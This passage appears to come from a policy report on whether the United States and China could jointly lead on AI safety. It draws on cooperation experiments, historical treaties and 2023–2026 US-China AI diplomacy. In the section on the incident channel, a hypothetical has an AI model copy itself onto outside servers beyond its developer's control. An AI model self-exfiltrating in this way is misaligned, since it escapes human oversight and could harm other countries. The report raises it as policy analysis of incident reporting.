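Conditional offers may be less persuasive to the public than unconditional ones. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten countries with high carbon emissions and found that only unconditional pledges by one government increased public support for ambitious climate policy in other countries. Two leaders may therefore do best to make their commitments conditional on each other but not on what followers do. This would protect each leader if the other reneged, and followers would see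 a commitment that didn't depend on them. No experiment has tested this combination.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

If everyone knew how much effort it took to avoid a shared catastrophe, fear of it might make leaders and promises unnecessary. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each player started with €31 and could spend €11 of it on chips for the group. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. In the basic version, everyone lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

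In other versions, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, or both could vary. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values after the players had chosen.

| What the players knew | Average chips bought by a group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold and the loss | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| The threshold only | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
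| The loss only | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold, but uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe did no harm. When players knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, one person broke a pledge. When only the threshold was unknown, players pledged an average of 15.8 chips each but bought about half that.

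A known threshold makes every player's contribution essential. If the other nine buy 15 chips each, the tenth gets €32.50 by doing the same and only €22.75 by buying none, because the group then misses the threshold. With an unknown threshold, the group must buy 200 chips, or 20 each, to be sure of safety. If the other nine do so, the tenth gets €30 by joining them but €37 on average by buying none, since the group still has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Every player is tempted in the same way, so the group buys far too little.

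A group can tolerate more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger. In the basic game, each chip within the uncertain range lowers the risk slightly, but a €1 chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction that cooperation succeeds when the range is narrower than such a dividing line and fails when it is wider, and their results strongly supported it. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would be about 158 chips, and the uncertainty in the original experiment would no longer destroy cooperation. Governments that expect an AI catastrophe to be enormous might therefore cooperate despite considerable uncertainty, while those that expect a smaller one might not.

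Researchers don't know at what level of capability AI systems would become catastrophically dangerous. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model know where the safety threshold lies, so the model may make cooperation look easier than it is. Better tests could help by narrowing the range of possible thresholds, even if they didn't directly make any system safer. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports that people cooperate more when they know a threshold exists, even if they don't know exactly where, than when there isn't one. In Barrett and Dannenberg's first experiment, all the players chose at the same time, so the results don't show whether one or two leaders could have helped the failed groups succeed.

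### From students to states

The percentages in these experiments are a poor guide to what governments would do. The students played for the price of a few meals, with money the experimenters had just given them. They also chose for themselves, whereas a president has to persuade a legislature, an army and an industry that would bear much of the cost. The differences between treatments are more useful, especially where they have a clear explanation, such as the value of a leader's private information or the temptation created by an uncertain threshold.

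The experiments probably overstate how well leadership works because they lacked military rivalry. A player who earned less than a partner had no reason to fear an attack. In the two-leader game, a leader who gives one more token without an agreement loses 0.3 tokens on average if each follower has a 50% chance of responding, while the co-leader gains 0.7. If the first leader cares half as much about this one-token gap as about its own earnings, the loss feels like 0.8 tokens. An agreement to contribute equally would remove the gap between the leaders, so agreement matters more for rival states than for students.

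The experimenters also reported every contribution accurately, and in some designs a computer carried out the leader's promise. A published safety test is almost as easy to observe, but a pause in training is harder to observe, so followers might not believe that the leaders have paused.

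## Historical cases of joint leadership

Governments have faced this problem outside the laboratory, sometimes alongside rivals they were preparing to fight. The table uses the same four questions to compare five cases and a related agreement on HFCs (refrigerant gases), which the United States and China jointly supported.

| Case | What the leaders supplied | Could they exclude outsiders? | What induced others to join | What happened |
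|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation, 1967–68 | An agreed text and its enforcement | Not from a lower risk of nuclear war, but from fuel, technology and protection | Changes to the text, civil nuclear help, security guarantees, threats | 191 members, but nine nuclear-armed states |
| Smallpox, 1958–80 | Vaccine, money and staff | Not from eradication | Free help | Eradication |
| Ozone layer, from 1987 | Early cuts in harmful chemicals | Not from the ozone layer, but from trade and aid | Trade limits and a fund | Universal membership |
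| Climate, 2014 | Two national targets | No | Example and some aid | Paris Agreement, which the United States left twice |
| HFCs, 2013 | Joint support for a phase-down | Not from a cooler climate, but from trade and aid | The ozone treaty's trade limits and fund | Kigali Amendment |
| Radiological weapons, 1979 | A joint draft | No | Very little | No treaty |

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known case of two rivals writing rules together and then persuading nearly every other country to join. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and bars all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons.

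Many countries wanted a nuclear non-proliferation treaty before the superpowers could agree on one. In 1961, the UN General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for such a treaty, according to the U.S. Department of State's official history, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. For several years the main obstacle was an American plan to share control of a nuclear force with NATO allies, which Moscow thought would give West Germany access to the bomb. By the summer of 1966, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had concluded that the plan was dead, according to a declassified history of the agency's work (ACDA 2025). Washington and Moscow began private talks that fall, and by the end of the year they had tentatively agreed that nuclear states would not transfer weapons and other states would not acquire them.

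On August 24, 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva that they jointly chaired. The same day, the United States sent embassies around the world the U.S. Department of State's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, which explained the draft and asked for support. In *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, President Johnson (1967) tried to head off the complaint that some nations had nuclear weapons while others didn't, arguing that the issue was instead whether nations could stop a bad situation from getting worse.

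The countries without nuclear weapons wanted more than that. The August draft contained no agreed language on safeguards (inspections to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons) and no article on disarmament, as the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) points out. Over the next ten months, these countries won several changes:

- **Disarmament:** Mexico proposed in September 1967 that the treaty oblige nuclear powers to act on disarmament. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (2018) traces the resulting Article VI to the fear of permanent "second class status." The final version requires only negotiations in good faith.
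- **Inspections:** Members of Euratom, a European nuclear organization with its own inspectors, won the right to negotiate jointly with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). To answer complaints that inspections would put other countries' industries at a disadvantage, the United States and Britain offered to open most of their own civilian facilities too.
- **Civil nuclear help:** The treaty promised members access to materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy.
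- **Security assurances:** The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain declared that they would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear member with nuclear weapons.

These concessions varied in value. Access to reactor fuel was worth a great deal to a country planning nuclear power plants. The security assurance was weaker, because each of the three governments offering it could veto any Security Council action. In 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had suggested a stronger promise, never to use nuclear weapons against members that had none on their territory. ACDA records that the United States disliked this offer partly because it would have excluded allies that hosted American weapons. ACDA also reports that US diplomats stopped India from circulating a rival draft, which would have combined nuclear disarmament with inspections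 for everyone.

On June 12, 1968, 95 countries in the General Assembly voted for the resolution commending the treaty's seventh version. The IAEA lists 4 votes against and 21 abstentions, including those of France, India and Brazil. The three sponsors and 59 other countries signed the treaty when it opened for signature on July 1.

Countries that held out were often concerned about their neighbors. India wanted to keep its options open because of China and Pakistan, Pakistan wouldn't join without India, and Argentina and Chile waited for Brazil. Several American allies also hesitated, including West Germany, which was undecided, and Australia, whose prime minister didn't want to give up the nuclear option for 25 years. France, China, Argentina, Brazil and Chile all joined in the 1990s. The treaty had 191 parties by May 2026, according to the Associated Press (Lederer, 2026). India, Pakistan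 and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but later renounced the treaty.

### Private deals and superpower collusion

The treaty's general terms were only part of what the superpowers offered. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains why they also made private deals. In Verdier's model, each non-nuclear state has a local rival. Having the bomb when the rival doesn't is worth z to a state, and building it costs c, which is less than z. The nuclear powers offer a payment, a, to any state that joins and disarms, and they impose a sanction, d, on any state that stays out. If its rival joins, a state gets a by joining and complying, or z − c − d by staying out and building the bomb. It therefore joins if:

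a ≥ z − c − d

The condition is the same if the rival builds a bomb. For example, suppose c is 4, d is 3, the treaty's standard terms are worth 1 to every member, and the nuclear powers would pay at most 15 for each state that joins.

| Value of the bomb to the state (z) | Payment needed | Best policy for the nuclear powers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | Offer the standard terms |
| 12 | 5 | Add a private deal worth 4 |
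| 30 | 23 | Leave the state out and impose the sanction |

A treaty with terms good enough to attract the middle state would give the first state 4 more than it needs to join. Private deals avoid that waste, but each takes time to negotiate. Stone and colleagues' model of leadership doesn't allow such deals.

Verdier finds countries in all three groups. Mexico, Ecuador and Peru ratified quickly, which gave them access to American fuel for research reactors. South Korea needed more persuasion in the 1970s, when it planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for bombs. The United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, promised to keep its troops in South Korea, and blocked the sale. India, Pakistan and Israel were in the third group. Verdier also finds that a country's decision to join was statistically related to its burden of compliance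 and the private incentives it received.

Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single actor, which leaves out the hardest part of bilateral leadership. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) ask why two enemies would enforce the treaty together. In their model, most states will give up nuclear weapons if others do, but a few want them regardless. The superpowers have to coerce those few, which is practical only if most other states comply voluntarily.

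Suppose preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 60 to each superpower, and coercing one holdout takes resources worth 10. Coercing up to 12 holdouts is worthwhile if the superpowers act together, but only up to 6 if one acts alone. If there are 30 holdouts, the superpowers will give up. Enforcement also encourages voluntary compliance, because a country is more willing to forgo nuclear weapons if it expects the superpowers to stop its neighbors from getting them.

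The superpowers also had to trust each other not to make exceptions for allies. If the United States armed its allies, the Soviet Union would arm its own, so neither would gain much advantage and both would lose influence over the newly armed states. Coe makes this argument in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), a set of reviews of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*. Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers learned this from experience, after France and China built their own nuclear weapons and became difficult allies.

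Coe and Vaynman call the United States and the Soviet Union's cooperation on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty collusion because the two superpowers reached it privately, sometimes disguised it, and it disadvantaged certain other states. Their evidence comes from the treaty's negotiation and from a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. The superpowers pressed states to accept the treaty and generally avoided helping those that wanted nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had not found.

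Historians have questioned parts of this account. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), Leopoldo Nuti argues that France and China were not the main reason for the change. In his view, both superpowers needed to stabilize Europe once the Soviet Union could strike American cities, and Moscow most feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had already signed the treaty, and Moscow didn't criticize the test.

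The United States also made exceptions for Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. After failing to stop them from building nuclear weapons, it settled for asking them not to test or reveal the weapons. The two superpowers cooperated closely when both feared the same country, but they were much less strict when a useful partner wanted nuclear weapons. An agreement between the United States and China on AI would face the same problem if a partner of either country broke the rules.

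Before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, US intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons. Five more countries have built them since, including South Africa, which gave them up. The National Security Archive cites two Norwegian analysts who believe there would be many more nuclear-armed states without the treaty. It also cites political scientist Etel Solingen, who gives the treaty some credit but thinks leaders' need to survive politically at home may have mattered more.

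The inducements also depended on having few suppliers. According to Verdier, the superpowers had an effective monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977 and used it to demand full inspections even from countries outside the treaty. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues more generally that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapons program when suppliers form a cartel, and that competition among great powers makes cartels harder to maintain. Bell and colleagues (2023) expect the United States to "pay more" for non-proliferation deals as its sources of influence decline.

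Cooperation among the leaders has weakened as well. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the regime. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on language criticizing Iran. Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

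### Smallpox eradication

In 1958, the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home in the 1930s, but travelers kept bringing it back from Asia. The Soviet government offered 25 million doses of vaccine at first and gave away more than 1.4 billion over the next two decades.

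The United States focused on malaria and did little about smallpox until 1965, when President Johnson backed the campaign. The US government then financed vaccination in 20 countries in West and Central Africa, and the American epidemiologist D. A. Henderson ran WHO's intensified program from 1967. The Soviet Union had acted first and the United States joined years later, rather like the leader and "first follower" in Cartwright and colleagues' experiment. The superpowers never negotiated a joint plan like the NPT drafts.

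From 1967 on, the smallpox eradication campaign cost about $300 million. The infected countries paid roughly two-thirds, and foreign donors paid the rest, about $98 million. The United States no longer had smallpox but was spending around $150 million a year to protect itself from it, so it could have paid the donors' whole share and recovered the money within a year of ending those precautions. By that measure, the world was a privileged group. Even so, WHO's members approved the budget for the intensified program by only two votes. Many of them doubted that eradication was possible, especially because the malaria campaign was going badly.

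Smallpox eradication depended on the last infected country, which made it a weakest-link problem and gave donors no reason to withhold vaccine. Ethiopia's government was more worried about malaria and didn't start a smallpox program until 1971. Foreign donors supplied money, vehicles and volunteers. By the time Ethiopia stopped the disease in 1976, smallpox had spread to Somalia, where a hospital cook named Ali Maow Maalin caught the last natural case in October 1977. Until then, outbreaks in two of the world's poorest countries meant that every other country had to stay prepared for smallpox.

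Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal hosts, it caused a visible rash, and a single vaccination protected people for years. A health worker in a remote village could tell whether the campaign was working, whereas AI developers have no equally simple test of whether a model is safe.

The Soviet Union helped eradicate smallpox but also exploited the result. It secretly developed the virus as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in its biological weapons program. Such a weapon became more dangerous as countries stopped vaccinating their populations. Rivals that jointly reduce an AI risk should likewise expect each other to look for military advantages in the new situation.

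### The ozone layer

The treaty to protect the ozone layer had more than two leaders. In the mid-1980s, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries pushed for limits on CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful sunlight. The European Community, a major exporter of CFCs, resisted at first. In 1987 both sides agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

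The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the country would gain from making the first cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals on its own. But the ozone layer would have suffered if factories had moved to countries without limits. China and India were a particular concern because hundreds of millions of people there were likely to buy refrigerators. The treaty's supporters could not exclude either country from the benefits of a healthier ozone layer, so they tied membership to two things they could withhold.

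The Montreal Protocol used trade limits and funding to encourage countries to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later to stop selling to them, and the limits extended to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. In 1990 the members created a fund to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, and members agreed to add $80 million if China and India joined. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to make the required cuts in CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

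A hypothetical example shows how the fund and the trade limits worked together. If giving up CFCs costs a country 6, and its own cuts bring it extra protection from sunlight worth only 1, it is 5 better off staying out and letting others protect the ozone layer. If the fund pays 3 of the cost, the country is still 2 better off staying out. But if it would also lose 4 in trade by staying out, it is 2 better off joining. The trade limits alone would not be enough, because without the fund the country would still be 1 better off staying out.

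The trade threat was credible because carrying it out did members little harm and even protected their manufacturers from foreign competitors that still used cheap CFCs. The threat grew stronger with each new member, since countries outside the agreement had fewer countries to trade with. A threat by the leaders to resume destroying the ozone layer could never have been as credible, because doing so would have hurt them too.

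Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040. However, the treaty had advantages besides joint leadership. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was developing substitutes and came to support international limits. Scientists can also detect violations from a distance. In 2018, they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply.

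### Climate targets and HFCs

On November 12, 2014, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced their countries' climate targets in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak by around 2030, and the country would get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030. Neither country's targets were binding or conditional on the other's performance.

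The announcement came 13 months before almost every country adopted the Paris Agreement, which lets each government set its own target. Supporters argue that the announcement broke a long deadlock. Poorer countries had refused to accept limits while China, the largest emitter, had none, and American politicians had used China's position as a reason not to act.

The wording of the Paris Agreement is some direct evidence of the joint announcement's influence. The announcement added the phrase "in light of different national circumstances" to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, and negotiators used the same phrase in Lima a month later and again in Paris. This wording allowed China to accept a target without being classed with the rich countries.

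It's much less clear that the announcement changed how much other countries promised. Governments had already agreed in 2013 to prepare national pledges for Paris, and the European Union had set its target three weeks before the Beijing announcement. The American and Chinese targets may also have reflected what the two countries expected to do anyway, since many analysts already thought China's emissions would peak around 2030. The price of solar panels had been falling for years, which made ambitious pledges cheaper for everyone.

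The two countries' joint ratification of the Paris Agreement in September 2016 had a more definite effect. To enter into force, the agreement needed at least 55 countries representing at least 55% of global emissions, and the United States and China accounted for about 38% of emissions between them. It took effect on November 4, four days before Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Because members had to wait three years before giving a year's notice, the first US withdrawal didn't take effect until November 2020.

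President Joe Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021, but Trump withdrew again, effective January 2026. By 2024, US emissions were only about a fifth below their 2005 level, well short of the target for 2025. China reached its goal for non-fossil energy about five years early. No other country left the agreement during the first US withdrawal, so followers don't always copy a leader that leaves. The episode also shows that a joint announcement does little to bind the next government, so a Chinese leader negotiating over AI would have reason to ask how an American promise could survive an election.

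The two governments had more success with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which manufacturers adopted as substitutes for CFCs. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but many trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. From 2009, the United States, Canada, Mexico and some island states wanted to limit them under the Montreal Protocol, while China and India objected. In June 2013, Obama and Xi agreed to work together to phase them down through the protocol's institutions. After three more years of negotiations, its members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which will reduce the use of HFCs by more than 80% over about three decades.

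The ozone treaty's fund would help poorer countries pay for the switch away from HFCs, and the Kigali Amendment added a ban on trading HFCs with non-members from 2033. Countries could also start at different times: most rich countries began their cuts in 2019, China froze its use in 2024, and India has until 2028 to do the same. India kept resisting after China changed its position, so the US-China understanding alone didn't persuade it, and the later deadline probably helped.

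The HFC agreement initially fared better in American politics than the Paris Agreement. The US Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27 in 2022, with support from companies that made the replacement chemicals and stood to gain an advantage over foreign competitors. The Paris Agreement never went to the Senate, and it offered few companies a comparable advantage.

HFCs were also an easier problem than carbon dioxide, which comes from nearly every part of an economy. The United States and China could use an existing treaty that had trade limits, a fund and experienced staff, but they would have to build most of this for AI.

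### A joint draft that never became a treaty

In July 1979, after two years of negotiation, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban on radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. As in 1967, they brought an agreed text to a disarmament committee in Geneva and asked the other members to turn it into a treaty.

The committee's other members saw little value in the superpowers' proposed ban on radiological weapons. No army was known to have such weapons, and many non-aligned countries thought the superpowers were offering to ban something useless in place of nuclear disarmament. Sweden pointed out that an attack on a nuclear power plant could release far more radiation than a radiological weapon, and proposed banning such attacks. Sweden's proposal gained support after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But the United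 States and some other countries didn't want to include it in the treaty, and relations between the superpowers had already collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The committee discussed the subject for more than a decade without producing a treaty.

The NPT is a useful comparison because the same two leaders used almost the same procedure. In 1967 they offered what many countries wanted and rewrote the draft to get more support. The ban they offered in 1979 was one that hardly anyone needed, and they resisted the addition that would have made it more valuable. Countries that joined would have received no reactors, fuel or security guarantees. A proposal by the United States and China to ban a type of AI that nobody was building would probably get a similar reception.

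### Selection bias and followers' own interests

People remember joint initiatives that produced famous treaties and forget most of the others. In January 1966, President Johnson proposed seven measures to slow the arms race, including a complete ban on nuclear tests and a freeze on missiles. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, only the non-proliferation treaty proved negotiable. A study that began with that treaty would miss the other six proposals.

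Counting the joint drafts themselves reduces this bias. Besides the NPT and the radiological weapons proposal, the superpowers presented joint or identical drafts on nuclear weapons on the seabed in 1969, biological weapons in 1971 and environmental warfare in 1975. All three became treaties within two years. Four of the five drafts therefore succeeded, which suggests that recruiting followers was easier than getting the two leaders to agree.

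Counting signed treaties still overstates how much of the public good the leaders supplied. Countries gave up little by promising not to put nuclear weapons on the seabed or use the weather as a weapon. The ban on biological weapons required them to give up more, and the Soviet Union responded by secretly building the largest biological weapons program in history.

Followers may also have joined for reasons unrelated to the leaders. In February 1967, six months before the identical NPT drafts, 14 Latin American countries signed a treaty banning nuclear weapons from their region. Among them were Mexico, Ecuador and Peru, which were also some of the quickest to ratify the NPT. The superpowers' fuel may have made joining more attractive, but it can't explain why these countries first renounced the bomb. Sweden's prime minister told the Americans in 1963 that his country had no desire to build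 nuclear weapons, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got them. The superpowers mattered to Sweden because they could restrain West Germany.

Selection bias can also make leadership look weaker than it was. Reviewers in Saunders and colleagues explain that a government expecting heavy sanctions may never start a nuclear program, so the sanctions researchers can observe are mostly those imposed on governments that were willing to bear them. Suppose 20 countries consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 15. If the other five go ahead and only one gives up after being sanctioned, sanctions seem to work 20% of the time, although sanctions or the threat of them kept 16 of the 20 countries from building a bomb.

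The most convincing evidence that leaders influenced followers comes from countries that changed course after the leaders changed an offer or a threat. China and India joined the ozone treaty soon after its members created the fund they had demanded, and South Korea gave up its plutonium plant under American pressure. In both cases, the leaders controlled something the followers wanted and couldn't easily get elsewhere. The 2014 climate targets didn't change other countries' incentives in this way, so it is much harder to tell whether any country adopted a stronger target because of them.

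## What the United States and China have done together

Since 2023, the United States and China have signed an international declaration on AI risks, agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and held at least two rounds of government talks on AI. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. None of this has required much of either country. They have not announced a shared safety test, a common standard or any limit on how fast they develop AI.

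### From Bletchley to Beijing

Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. The signatories recognized that AI could threaten human rights, privacy and fairness, and that misuse or loss of control could cause catastrophic harm, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The declaration imposed no specific obligations. China didn't join a further statement that governments issued at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

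That same month, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal bilateral talks on AI. They issued no joint statement, and the Chinese side used the meeting partly to object to American technology restrictions.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on November 16, 2024, that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement and notes that China's official summary made the same point. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). Every country would benefit if the promise made an accidental nuclear war less likely. But the two presidents offered no way to verify it, and neither country can inspect the other's command system.

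AI then slipped down the agenda. When President Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Xi listed AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the subjects on which the two countries could work together. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) described the White House's response as unclear. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, soybeans and beef but doesn't mention AI. The two governments agreed to start an official AI dialogue after the summit, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026).

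### Two accounts of the Washington summit

The first round of that dialogue took place in New York in September 2026, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China's commerce ministry said the meeting was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). The officials in charge of the AI talks were therefore also negotiating tariffs.

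After the visit, each government published its own list of results. The table compares the passages on AI in the White House's September *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
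| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two texts agree on almost everything except what to call the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it suggests something fake. China's foreign ministry later said it "respects the US side's wording," Mint reports, but it did not confirm that Xi had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence." The difference could matter because the American text, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), applies the term to "the applicable emerging technologies"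 without specifying which ones. An American official could take the channel to cover only the most advanced systems, while a Chinese official could take it to cover any AI system.

The passages on AI commit the two governments to talking and setting up the channel, but contain nothing about testing, standards or the pace of development. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but it could be useful if an AI system caused a military accident.

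Trump's public remarks also limited what the dialogue could cover, ruling out a joint slowdown for now and leaving little room for technical cooperation. Before the summit, he wrote that AI should stay "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi, speaking at the White House, instead stressed the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Afterwards, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that, because it was at least a year ahead, it was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

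### Does the incident channel work?

Six weeks after the summit, the two countries were still setting up the channel. Bessent said in a November 10 speech that they were establishing a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

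The two countries also have not defined what would trigger an alert. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) pointed out in September that the White House text left this open, along with which agencies would run the channel. Bessent had mentioned AI agents that behave uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups. He also suggested that the talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, describes a channel for major AI emergencies, which suggests a high threshold.

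Both governments have an obvious interest in reporting a terrorist group, but less in reporting an accident at one of their own leading laboratories. Suppose a government learns that a domestic model has copied itself onto outside servers, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it will reach the other country. If it does, the first government expects to suffer 100 units of harm, including retaliation, or 40 if it gave a prompt warning. Warning therefore reduces its expected harm by 20% of 60, or 12 units. If the embarrassment and lost secrets from warning amount to 10 units of harm, the government sends the warning. If they amount to 30, it waits until the chance of spread passes 50%, when it may be too late to stop the model.

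The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on which events they must report to each other, such as any model copying itself outside its developer's control. A government that kept quiet would then be breaking an agreement. This would discourage silence only if the other side had a good chance of finding out later.

The channel is a club good with two members. Neither government's text provides for passing warnings to other countries, so a country such as Brazil would benefit only if the United States or China stopped the danger or chose to share the warning.

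### Shenzhen and the "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI. AI would not be allowed to act autonomously in "major military actions," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced that they had also agreed on some "joint guardrails." He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," but not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

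VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement on military AI. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi's proposal is more general than the military agreement Bessent described. The only account of the guardrails is Trump's, and he named no rule that either country would have to follow.

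The Shenzhen agreement is supposed to cover many more kinds of military decision than the 2024 nuclear statement, which covered only one. But both governments put the nuclear statement in writing, and the evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is one official's interview. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments would still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human participation is enough. For example, they would have to decide whether it is enough for an officer to have ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by an AI system.

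Each country also has reasons to doubt the other. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Liao warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command less than two months before the Shenzhen meeting, according to Frudd.

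UDN reported that the two governments had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for November 27. Bessent had said on November 10 that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release." Other countries could use those practices only if the two sides published them. Trump and Xi planned to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

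### What their policy documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues compared documents from each country written for domestic audiences to find subjects the two countries could usefully discuss. In April 2024, they collected 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. They took government documents from a database of digital policy and a report by Concordia AI, and added white papers and technical papers from AI companies. They left out international declarations, local rules, think-tank reports and court decisions.

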